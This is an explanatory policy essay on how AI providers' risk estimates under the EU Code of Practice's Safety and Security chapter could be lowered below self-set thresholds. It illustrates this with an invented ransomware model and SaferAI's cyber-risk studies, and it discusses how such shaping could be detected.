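# How AI providers could shape risk estimates to pass acceptance thresholds under the EU Code of Practice, and how that could be detected

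## What must a provider estimate under the EU Code, and who sets the threshold?

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary rulebook for providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Providers can follow it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Two of the rulebook's three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, Safety and Security (called "the Code" from here on), applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning models at the frontier of capability, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15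 providers.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that Meta declined to sign. The Commission's AI Office supervises all of these companies, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's enforcement framework.

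A provider that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. The provider's Framework describes these criteria and its general method. Its Model Report applies both to one model and gives the reasons for releasing it.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, contains the full sequence of steps that a provider must complete at least once before placing a model on the market. The provider first lists the model's risks (Measure 2.1). The list must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The provider itself determines which other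 risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society belong on the list.

For each risk, the provider then writes scenarios, which are descriptions of how the model could contribute to harm (Measure 2.2). The scenarios must be "appropriate" in number and level of detail, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. The Code sets no minimum number of scenarios and has no list of attackers or targets that every provider must cover.

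The provider then gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as incident data, expert interviews and forecasts (Measure 3.1), and tests the model itself (Measure 3.2). The tests can be question sets, simulated tasks, red-team attacks, or uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. The provider chooses the methods, but they must be at least state of the art and suit the risk. Appendix 3.2 adds requirements on how hard testers work to bring out what the model can do.

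In risk modelling (Measure 3.3), the provider connects the scenarios to the test results by specifying the steps that lead from the model to the harm. It uses this work to produce its risk estimate (Measure 3.4), and it may also choose the form of that estimate. The estimate may be a probability distribution, or ranges such as a percentage band paired with a band of damage in euros. It may also be a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or a pair like "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

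A numerical risk estimate is easier for outsiders to check than a verbal one. They can change the inputs behind a figure in euros one at a time and see how the result changes. If a provider rates the risk "moderate", there may be no calculation to redo, and outsiders cannot tell how close the risk was to being rated "high". The argument for using words is that a precise figure can suggest knowledge that nobody has. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable because there is little incident data, so the estimates rely mostly on modelling and expert judgement.

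Official guidance did not fill these gaps in the Code's first months. Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, found that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models covered which models count and how the Commission designates them, but not how a provider should assess a systemic risk.

### Tiers, thresholds and the safety margin

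After estimating a risk, the provider applies its acceptance criteria (Measure 4.1). For the four specified risks, these criteria must be risk tiers, and the provider must define each tier by what the model can do. The definition may also include the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), risk estimates, or another suitable metric. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, the provider may use a different kind of criterion, but only if tiers do not suit the risk.

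Every provider must produce a risk estimate, but it can choose whether to use that estimate to define its risk tiers. A company could define its cyber tiers purely by test scores and treat the estimate as one of several factors when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. CSET describes providers as comparing their risk estimates with predefined criteria, but this is accurate only where a provider has chosen to include estimates in those criteria.

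*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote for a hypothetical developer, has tiers defined purely by capability. A model reaches the first cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For the second tier, the challenges would take 40 hours. Neither definition includes a probability of harm or a sum of money.

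There is a reasonable argument for putting capabilities first, and Koessler and colleagues recommended something close to it a year before the Code appeared. They considered a limit on risk itself more principled, because capability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends heavily on how many malicious actors there are and how well society defends itself. But capability test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates, so they advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

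Either way, the provider sets the threshold. Older industries mostly do this differently. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos contrasted the Code with American aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He wanted regulators to move towards explicit limits for AI too, but granted that the field is too young to prescribe them for every risk. Palumbo objects on constitutional grounds, arguing that the AI Act's broad discretion lets companies and the Commission make political choices about contested public values, and that EU law reserves such choices for the legislature.

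The provider also decides which scenarios its threshold covers, over what period and in which territory, and whether it limits all the harm or only the part the model adds. A threshold means little without these details. Koessler and colleagues give an example from rocket launches. American rules once set three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. Had they applied the new limit to each hazard separately, they would have more than tripled the permitted risk. Similarly, a limit of EUR 100 million a year for one kind of cyberattack is far looser than the same limit for all kinds together.

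The Code does restrict the timing. The provider must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. CSET considers this advance commitment critical because it stops a provider from adjusting its tolerance when a release is at stake. That seems mostly right, but providers may update their Frameworks, and nothing in Measure 1.3 rules out raising a threshold after the test results are in. A provider that did so would have to record how and why in a dated changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

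The last element is the safety margin, the gap the provider keeps between its result and the threshold. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment is wrong (the Code mentions under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments), or that users get around the mitigations. Measure 4.1 gives no figure or formula for the margin. One provider might take 10% off its threshold and another 50%, and each could comply if its justification held up. The Model Report must include details of the margin, so the AI Office at least learns what the provider chose.

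### An invented ransomware model

A small risk model for ransomware shows how these parts fit together. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Every figure in the model is invented.

Suppose a provider has written a scenario in which criminal groups use its model to break into European companies. It assumes that 50 groups do this, that each makes 4 attempts a year, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that a successful attack does EUR 7 million of damage on average. That makes 200 attempts and 20 successful attacks a year:

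50 actors × 4 attempts × 10% success × EUR 7 million = EUR 140 million a year

The sum covers all damage from attacks in which these groups use the model. It subtracts nothing for attacks they would have managed anyway.

Suppose too that the provider's Framework has a cyber tier with two conditions. The model must be able to carry out most steps of an intrusion without expert help, and the estimated damage must exceed EUR 100 million a year. The provider set that threshold itself and added it to the capability condition, as Measure 4.1 permits. Tests show that the model meets the capability condition, so the damage estimate determines whether it is in the tier. At EUR 140 million, it is. The estimate would have to fall by about 29%, to EUR 100 million, to keep the model out.

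The example assumes that a low estimate may keep a model out of a tier that its capabilities would put it in, though the wording of Measure 4.1 leaves this unclear. It also leaves out the safety margin, which a real provider would have to include. A 20% margin would lower the working limit to EUR 80 million, and the estimate would then have to fall by 43%.

### What it costs to cross the line

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations, and then repeat identification, analysis and the acceptance decision. A model with strong enough mitigations can still go on sale, but repeating the process takes time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations, so a second full round could add a month,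 on top of the time needed to build new mitigations.

Each provider's Framework also lists the mitigations for each tier. METR attached the mitigations below to its two cyber tiers as an illustration, without claiming that they would be sufficient. "SL3" and "SL4" are the research organisation RAND's security levels for protecting a model's weights, the learned parameters that a thief would need to copy the model.

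| When | First cyber tier (8-hour challenges) | Second cyber tier (40-hour challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | SL3: stop theft by most malicious attackers | SL4: stop theft by sophisticated state-level attackers; tell government cyber agencies what to expect |
| Before internal use | No separate requirement | Full capabilities only for highly vetted teams; isolated test environments; logs of all use |
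| Before release | Identity checks for users of advanced cyber functions; monitoring and bans; refusal training and filters | Dual-use functions only for highly vetted users, with background checks; usage limits; real-time monitoring; by default no open release of the weights |

Some of these items are engineering costs. Others reduce sales, because a company that has to vet each customer cannot sell the same functions to everyone with a credit card, and a competitor may do so in the meantime. The provider bears these costs now, while most of the EUR 140 million in the ransomware example would fall on other people later, in attacks that may be hard to trace to any particular model.

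Koessler and colleagues argue that once a threshold ties a risk estimate to a release decision, a company has a reason to produce a low estimate. The uncertainty and subjectivity of the process let it get the result it wants with "an added veneer of plausibility". They also note that fixing the threshold in advance stops a company from arguing afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but increases the reward for finding less risk. This is an argument from incentives, and they cite no company that acted on it. It is one reason to follow their recommendation that estimates inform a decision without determining it. The ransomware provider has instead made its model's place in the tier depend on one number.

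Any pressure to pass is more likely to affect a provider's risk estimates than its threshold, even though the provider sets both. The threshold is a single visible choice, which the provider has to justify to the AI Office and may have to publish in summary. The provider also commits to it before knowing how capable its next models will be. An estimate depends on dozens of technical choices, many of them made close to release by people who know what result the company hopes for. Some providers may well write a threshold so high, such as EUR 200 million, that they have no need to shape their estimates, so a generous threshold deserves as much suspicion as a low estimate.

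Providers also have reasons not to understate risk. A provider that assures the AI Office that a risk is low, and whose model is then used in a major attack, will have a lot to explain to the same officials who receive its later Model Reports. The drafters evidently saw the danger of biased assessments, since Measure 8.3 lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, that assessment staff have the incentives and independence to assess risk without bias. It is hard to say how much these pressures weigh against the wish to avoid a delayed launch, and the balance probably differs between companies.

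### Honest error, motivated modelling and false reporting

An estimate that is too low may have an innocent explanation. Suppose the ransomware provider reports a success rate of 7% when the correct figure is 10%. The estimate drops to EUR 98 million, and the model stays out of the tier. This could have happened in three different ways.

In the case of honest error, a fault in the test software made some successful attacks look like failures. Nobody wanted the lower figure, and the same team could just as easily have made a mistake that raised the estimate to EUR 180 million. Over many assessments, such errors should make some estimates too high and others too low.

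In motivated modelling, a team might have two reasonable studies of comparable attacks, one pointing to 7% and one to 10%, and adopt the lower figure because the total then passes. Every statement in the Model Report may be true, and an independent expert might have picked the same study, but the team chose it for the wrong reason.

In false reporting, the team reports 7% even though its own tests gave 10% and it had no grounds for any other figure. An investigator who obtained both the internal record and the report could prove this, because the two contradict each other.

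The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A team that privately believes the figure is 10% but presents 7% as its best estimate has made a false statement about its own view, even if the 7% comes from a real study. Motivated modelling can also happen without anyone noticing. If a team arrives at EUR 140 million with a launch waiting, it will recheck its inputs for mistakes and probably find some. It would not have the same reason to check if the estimate were EUR 98 million. Each correction may be sound, but the team removes the errors that made the estimate too high and leaves those that made it too low.

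## How can the choice of scenarios lower an estimate?

The ransomware provider can lower its estimate from EUR 140 million to below EUR 100 million by changing which attacks the calculation covers, how it groups them, how many steps it divides each attack into, and how much damage it subtracts as damage that would have happened anyway. It can do this without changing the number of attacker groups, their attempts, the success rate or the average damage.

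### Leaving a path out

Suppose the provider divides its EUR 140 million by the size of the victim. Of the 200 attempts a year, 40 target large companies and 160 target small ones, and 10% succeed in both groups. A successful attack costs a large company EUR 20 million and a small one EUR 3.75 million:

Large companies: 4 attacks × EUR 20 million = EUR 80 million a year

Small companies: 16 attacks × EUR 3.75 million = EUR 60 million a year

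If the provider writes a scenario for large companies only, its estimate is EUR 80 million and the model stays out of the tier. Attacks on small companies count as zero, but every figure in the calculation is correct, so a reader of the Model Report has none to dispute.

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios, which leaves a provider some room to lower its estimate by choosing which ones to include. But Appendix 1.4 describes the cyber risk that every provider must assess as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, so a provider would struggle to defend a cyber assessment with no infrastructure scenario. The word "sophisticated" gives a provider only a weak argument for leaving out email fraud by amateurs, because the appendix also covers models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for attackers.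 A model that lets amateurs commit frauds they could not manage before fits that description, even if each fraud is simple.

A reader of the Model Report may never learn that the provider considered a scenario and dropped it. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe how it identified risks and what its risk modelling found, but has no separate item for rejected scenarios. Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep track of key decisions in its assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, so a record of the rejected scenario may exist.

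Leaving skilled attackers out of the scenarios can also weaken the testing. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good at getting results out of a model as the attackers in the provider's scenarios, so omitting skilled attackers lowers the minimum skill required of testers.

The choice of scenarios can lower an estimate without anyone intending it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A team that writes down scenarios as they come to mind will miss some.

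### How SaferAI chose nine scenarios

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has documented how it chose a set of cyber scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines lists of attackers, targets and methods of attack. For attackers, it uses a RAND scale from OC1 (attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). The lists produce 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail.

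Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this method to choose nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They favoured attacks that have happened often, dropped unrealistic ones and removed near-duplicates. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers a noticeable advantage. Four cybersecurity experts helped them revise the list several times, and an expert then reviewed each model of what the risk would be without AI.

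The team estimated the yearly damage in each scenario without AI and with the best AI of late 2025. Language models simulating experts produced most of the estimates for the case with AI.

| Attacker level | Attack | Damage with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Email fraud | Higher (largest rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing access to networks and selling it | Higher |
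| OC3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Higher |
| OC5 | State espionage | Lower |

Seven of the nine scenarios showed uplift, but a provider that had modelled only state espionage and ransomware against large companies would have reported that AI reduces the damage.

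The two ransomware scenarios have the same level of attacker and the same method, and differ only in the size of the victim. A provider could have called them near-duplicates and dropped either one. Murray and colleagues kept both to see whether AI helps attackers move on to larger, better-defended targets. The hypothetical provider that modelled only large companies would have kept the scenario that showed no uplift.

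The team selected the nine scenarios for expected uplift, not at random, so the results don't show that AI worsens seven-ninths of all cyberattacks. The two decreases may also be partly an artefact. The language models predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which pulled the averages down. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

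If anything, the possible artefact makes selection more worrying, because a team that picks scenarios for their low results will also select errors that happened to lower those results.

Expert review may not catch this. In a check described in the method paper, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a reviewer had to assess, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and he had the false figures in front of him. The check did not test whether he would notice a missing scenario.

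### Splitting one risk into several

The provider could include both groups of victims and still pass by treating the EUR 80 million and the EUR 60 million of damage as separate scenarios and comparing each with the EUR 100 million threshold. With ten scenarios judged this way, it could accept almost EUR 1 billion of damage a year.

The Code rules out the simplest method, which is to split a risk into scenarios and judge each one separately. Measure 4.1 applies the acceptance criteria to each systemic risk, and large-scale cyberattacks are one systemic risk however many scenarios describe them. Measure 3.4 likewise requires an estimate for the risk as a whole. The provider must also show that the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, so passing cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation one at a time is not enough.

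The Code doesn't give a method for combining scenarios. A provider can add up the expected damage from each one, but combining probabilities takes a little more calculation. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and two independent scenarios each have a 6% chance. Each is below the threshold on its own, but the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (0.94 × 0.94), or 11.6%, which is above it. If the scenarios have verbal ratings, the provider can decide for itself whether two "moderate" scenarios make a moderate risk or a high one.

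Adding up the scenarios can also overstate the risk. In SaferAI's scenario about selling network access, much of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the access for an attack such as ransomware. A separate ransomware scenario might count the same damage again. A provider may therefore have a good reason to report less than the sum, but it should subtract only the overlap. To get from EUR 140 million to EUR 100 million, the ransomware provider would have to find EUR 40 million of damage that appears in both scenarios, but its scenarios cover different victims and so don't overlap.

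### Adding steps to an attack

A risk model often breaks an attack into steps and multiplies the steps' probabilities. If an attack has five necessary steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. With ten such steps, it succeeds 11% of the time.

This is enough to bring the ransomware estimate below its threshold. Suppose the provider replaces the 10% success rate with a chain of steps that each have an 80% chance of success. Ten steps give an estimate of about EUR 150 million a year, and twelve give EUR 96 million. A reviewer might find 80% generous for each step and not notice that the total is too low.

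Extra steps do not lower a correctly calculated estimate. The exact rule uses conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

A provider can split a step with a 64% chance of success into two steps of 80% each, and the product is still 64%. The estimate falls only if the new steps get probabilities that are too low for their place in the chain, or if attackers do not need those steps.

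A common mistake is to count the same obstacle twice. Suppose antivirus software blocks an attacker's malware 36% of the time, so the step "run the malware" has a 64% chance of success. If the team adds a step called "evade detection" for the same software, also at 64%, the estimated chance of completing both steps drops to 41%. But malware that has run has already got past the software, so the added step should have a probability of 100%.

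Murray and colleagues handled this by sometimes leaving out evasion or setting its probability to 100%. They did the same with some preparatory steps, because a group that fails at preparation never launches an attack, which already lowers the number of attempts.

Less obviously, multiplying the average success rates for each step gives too low an estimate when some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose half the groups are skilled and complete each step 95% of the time, while the rest manage 65%, for an average of 80%. Over ten steps, the skilled groups succeed 60% of the time and the others 1%, so the overall rate is about 31%, almost three times the 11% that comes from multiplying the averages. The rate is higher because the groups that reach the later steps are mostly the skilled ones, whose chances there are better than average. SaferAI's team tried to account for this dependence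 between steps by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded.

A chain can also include a step that attackers don't need. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Clop used to steal its victims' data and encrypt it, but now increasingly just steals it. If a model treats encryption as necessary, an attack that only steals data counts as a failure and adds nothing to the estimated damage.

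There are good reasons to use detailed chains. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues argue that smaller steps are easier to estimate and make it clearer where AI helps. They acknowledge that a detailed chain will miss some real routes that an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for. They therefore avoid splitting a step when the choice of sub-steps would add more error than it removes, typically when data already exist on the overall outcome. Those data can also be used to check a long chain. If past ransomware attempts succeeded 10% of the time and a twelve-step model without AI gives 7%, the provider should explain the difference.

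### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The ransomware provider's EUR 140 million includes attacks that the groups would have managed without its model. It could instead report marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline situation. Suppose the same groups would do EUR 90 million of damage without AI and EUR 120 million with a rival's model that is already on sale. The provider then has three possible figures:

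| Baseline | Reported damage per year |
|---|---|
| None: count all damage | EUR 140 million |
| The same groups without AI | EUR 50 million |
| The same groups with the rival's model | EUR 20 million |

Only the first is above EUR 100 million. Subtracting a baseline is reasonable in itself, because it shows what difference the model makes. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) says that using marginal risk is generally sensible and that it is easier to measure than total risk. But a provider that switches from total to added damage without lowering its threshold has relaxed its criteria.

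Rival models are the most questionable baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so did not meaningfully increase overall risk and OpenAI announced the change. Meta put the comparison into the threshold itself, which a model reached only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model. Under a literal reading, two equally capable models could each keep the other below the threshold.

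The EUR 20 million figure assumes that every group would otherwise have used the rival's model, but attackers may not know what that model can do or may find it hard to switch. If half the groups would have used no AI, the baseline falls to EUR 105 million and the added damage rises to EUR 35 million. Attackers might also do more harm by combining two models than by using either alone. Subtracting the baseline makes even less sense for loss of control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double the probability.

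Small increases can also add up. Suppose five models are released one after another, and each adds EUR 25 million to the yearly damage compared with the one before. Every provider reports EUR 25 million and passes. Together the models have added EUR 125 million, which a fixed no-AI baseline would have shown. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected.

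The Code only partly settles whether providers may use competitors' models as a baseline for risk. Commitment 6 exempts a provider from security measures for a model that is less capable than one already free to download. According to Williams and colleagues, it is less clear whether providers may use competitors as a baseline for safety risks. Appendix 2 allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but only if the provider knows the reference model's technical details, which largely excludes rivals' closed models. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, except for minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. For a full assessment, Measure 4.1 does not specify a baseline.

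### Can a narrow set be good enough?

A provider can defend a small set of scenarios by pointing to the work each one takes. SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. At that rate, all 560 combinations would require 28,000. This is a convincing reason not to model everything in detail, but it hardly justifies counting the rest as zero. The provider often knows that zero is wrong, and a rough figure for each omitted path would take little work.

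Narrow scenarios are also easier to estimate well, and Murray and colleagues often narrowed theirs for this reason. They acknowledge that someone deciding whether to release a model would want to know its effect on total cyber risk, which nine narrow scenarios do not provide. They recommend using their results to make comparisons and set priorities. A provider whose threshold covers all ransomware damage would need an estimate of the total damage.

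A provider could still argue that a few scenarios can represent the rest. This works if the provider scales up the result. For example, if past incidents show that large companies bear 57% of ransomware damage, dividing the EUR 80 million by 0.57 brings the estimate back to EUR 140 million. A provider that compares the unscaled EUR 80 million with the threshold counts only the damage in the scenarios it chose, even if it calls them representative.

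Scaling assumes that AI helps attackers as much in the scenarios left out as in those included. SaferAI's two ransomware results suggest that this may be false even for closely related attacks. Scaling also fails for new kinds of attack, which have no past damage to scale from.

The selection rules matter as much as the number of scenarios. SaferAI looked for scenarios in which AI would help attackers, which made its set more likely to show risk. A provider could drop that rule, keep the ones about past frequency, realism and duplicates, and end up with familiar attacks in which AI makes little difference. It could still give a plausible reason for each exclusion. An outsider could not easily tell whether the provider chose its rules before or after seeing the estimates, unless it had fixed its list of scenarios in advance or used one common to all providers.

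## How can assumptions and expert judgement lower an estimate?

Even if nobody disputes a provider's list of scenarios, the provider still has to supply the numbers. The ransomware model needs the number of groups, their attempts per year, their success rate and the average damage. Criminals don't publish this information and victims often don't report attacks, so the provider has to estimate the figures from surveys, incident data and expert judgement, each of which leaves some room for choice.

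### How small changes multiply

Suppose the provider looks at its four inputs again and lowers each one a little:

| Input | First version | Second version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 45 | −10% |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 3.5 | −12.5% |
| Success rate | 10% | 9% | −10% |
| Average damage | EUR 7 million | EUR 6 million | −14% |
| **Total per year** | **EUR 140 million** | **EUR 85 million** | **−39%** |

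No input changed by more than 15%, but the total fell by 39% and is now below the EUR 100 million threshold, so the model passes. With a 20% safety margin, the limit would be EUR 80 million and the model would still fail. Without that margin, four equal cuts of just over 8% would have been enough to pass.

Raising the inputs by similar amounts, to 55 groups, 4.5 attempts, 11% and EUR 8 million, gives a total of EUR 218 million. So a reviewer who accepts an error of up to 15% in each input has in effect accepted any total from EUR 85 million to EUR 218 million. Honest errors would partly cancel out. If each input is equally likely to be too high or too low, all four will be too low only one time in sixteen. A team that wants a low total will tend to lower all four.

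The more inputs a model has, the less each one needs to change to lower the estimate by a given amount. Murray and colleagues published one of their nine cyber models in full, covering ransomware attacks carried out without AI on small companies. It assumes 10 groups, 200 attacks per group per year, a 6.4% success rate and damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack, which comes to $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, all of them uncertain. Lowering each probability by a twentieth would cut the total by 37%. The probability for running malicious code, for example, would fall from 50% to 47.5%, which no reviewer could call wrong because the team's own plausible range for this step was 20% to 90%.

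Comparing the result with a known total gives some protection against a lowered estimate. Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransom income in their model to all the groups they believed were active, and got about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis had estimated worldwide ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The team called the two figures similar, which is fair given the state of the data, but the first is 26% lower. A check this loose would catch an estimate that is several times too high or too low, but it would probably miss the 29% cut that the ransomware provider needs.

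### Choosing among defensible models

Published sources often disagree by far more than 15%. Murray and colleagues had two sources that gave the share of victims who pay a ransom as about 30%, and a survey by the security company Sophos in which 56% had paid and recovered their data. They chose 30%, partly because the survey seemed to cover each company's worst attack. For the cost of recovery, Sophos reported $1.5 million for small companies in 2024 and $638,000 for a comparable group in 2025. The team used about $650,000, and the 2024 figure would have raised the total from $102 million to about $213 million.

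Preferring the newer survey is reasonable, and nothing suggests that the team wanted a low result. But a provider that wanted a low result could have given the same reason. If the newer survey had shown the higher cost, that provider could have averaged the two years and argued that the average was more stable.

A simple calculation shows how much a provider can gain by choosing among several defensible models. Suppose estimates from competent, neutral teams would follow a lognormal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to fall below half the median as above double the median. If the median is EUR 140 million and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 0.5, about two-thirds of the estimates lie between EUR 85 million and EUR 231 million.

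One such estimate falls below EUR 100 million about 25% of the time. If a provider makes five independent estimates, the chance that the lowest is below the threshold is:

1 − (1 − 0.25)^5 = 0.76, or about 76%

The lowest of the five estimates will typically be around EUR 80 million. A provider has the same 76% chance of passing if its team makes up to five estimates one at a time, revising its approach whenever the result seems implausibly high and stopping as soon as one passes. Each revision may look like an improvement to the people making it.

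The 76% assumes that the five estimates are independent, but models built by one team usually share data and modelling habits. If the logarithms of the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to about 57%, which is still more than double the chance for a single estimate. The spread of defensible estimates is unknown for most AI risks, but expert studies suggest it can be much wider than in this example.

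### SaferAI's experts and language models

Often no survey has measured how AI affects an attack, so providers have to ask people to judge the effect. The most detailed public example is a December 2025 study by Murray and colleagues. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part, working on one scenario, ransomware against small companies.

The experts estimated how a model's test results would change each factor in the calculation. The team used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid a reward. For each factor, the experts looked at five tasks of increasing difficulty. They assumed that a given task was the hardest one the AI could solve, then estimated how many groups would attack or how often a particular step would succeed.

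For every such question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by forecasters with a strong record of accurate predictions. After the workshop, each expert gave a final set of estimates alone.

The team turned each answer into a probability distribution and combined them with a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of total yearly damage.

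This process takes experts weeks or months, so the team also tried language models as substitutes. It wrote five profiles of imaginary cybersecurity experts and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of each. On the ransomware scenario the team could compare the two groups:

| What the team compared | Language models against human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, such as the success of a step | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% apart |
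| Quantities, such as the number of groups | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk due to AI | Lower, in places by more than a factor of ten |

Estimates that agree on most steps can end so far apart because the quantities are multiplied together. If the language models put just two of the quantities 70% lower than the humans do, the product of the two is 91% lower, an elevenfold difference.

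Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, since there are no data on what attackers would do with an AI that can solve a given puzzle. Murray and colleagues consider it possible that their language models underestimated total risk throughout. But a provider could defend using language models because they are fast and cheap, and could truthfully write that the models came within 6% of human experts on probabilities. A reader might not realise that the models' estimate of total risk could still be ten times lower than the experts'. A provider could also rerun the estimate five times at almost no cost, since writing new profiles or rewording the prompt takes minutes, whereas recruiting a new human panel takes months.

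The choice of benchmark can also lower an estimate. Human estimates of AI's effect rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench, though the team could not tell whether this came from the benchmarks or from the tasks it had picked. Some links between benchmarks and risk factors were also weak. The team linked ransom size to Cybench because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, but noted that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Experts who consider a benchmark irrelevant to a factor will see little reason to raise their estimate of that factor when a model does well on the benchmark.

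### Choosing the experts

A smaller trial shows how much an estimate can depend on who sits on the panel. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a single step, the creation of working malware by a crime group, and told them the group had a 25% chance of succeeding without AI. Of the 20 people invited, seven answered every question. Two of those were excluded for misreading what was asked, leaving five complete sets of answers.

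The experts worked in two groups, with the same information and procedure. One question was how likely success would be with an AI that could solve a puzzle that took the fastest human team about four hours. The three experts in the first group who answered settled on 55% to 60%. The two in the second group both said 33%.

The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The second group thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware development involves many connected problems. They also thought that few criminals know how to get the most out of an AI. Both views are reasonable, and five people are too few to show which is more common. But the second group's average is 43% lower. If the ransomware provider's success rate depended on this step alone, replacing the first group with the second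 would lower its estimate from EUR 140 million to EUR 79 million.

A provider may know in advance which view an expert holds, because people in this small field discuss their views publicly. It could fill a panel with highly qualified sceptics. It can also exclude experts after they have answered. Excluding people who misread the question, as Murray and colleagues did, is good practice, but anyone who decides on exclusions after seeing the answers knows whether each one will raise or lower the average.

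A provider could also lower an estimate through the figures it shows to experts. In their December study, Murray and colleagues warned that a reviewer who receives a finished model may stay close to its values. For example, an expert who is shown a draft with a 7% success rate might correct it to 8%, but would have estimated 10% without seeing the draft.

### Combining the answers

Even with a fixed panel, the provider has to decide how to turn many answers into one. Suppose nine experts estimate the yearly ransomware damage at EUR 25, 50, 60, 75, 90, 110, 150, 220 and 480 million. Five common rules give these results:

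| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of all nine | EUR 140 million |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | EUR 108 million |
| Geometric mean (the ninth root of the product) | EUR 99 million |
| Mean without the highest, treated as an outlier | EUR 98 million |
| Median | EUR 90 million |

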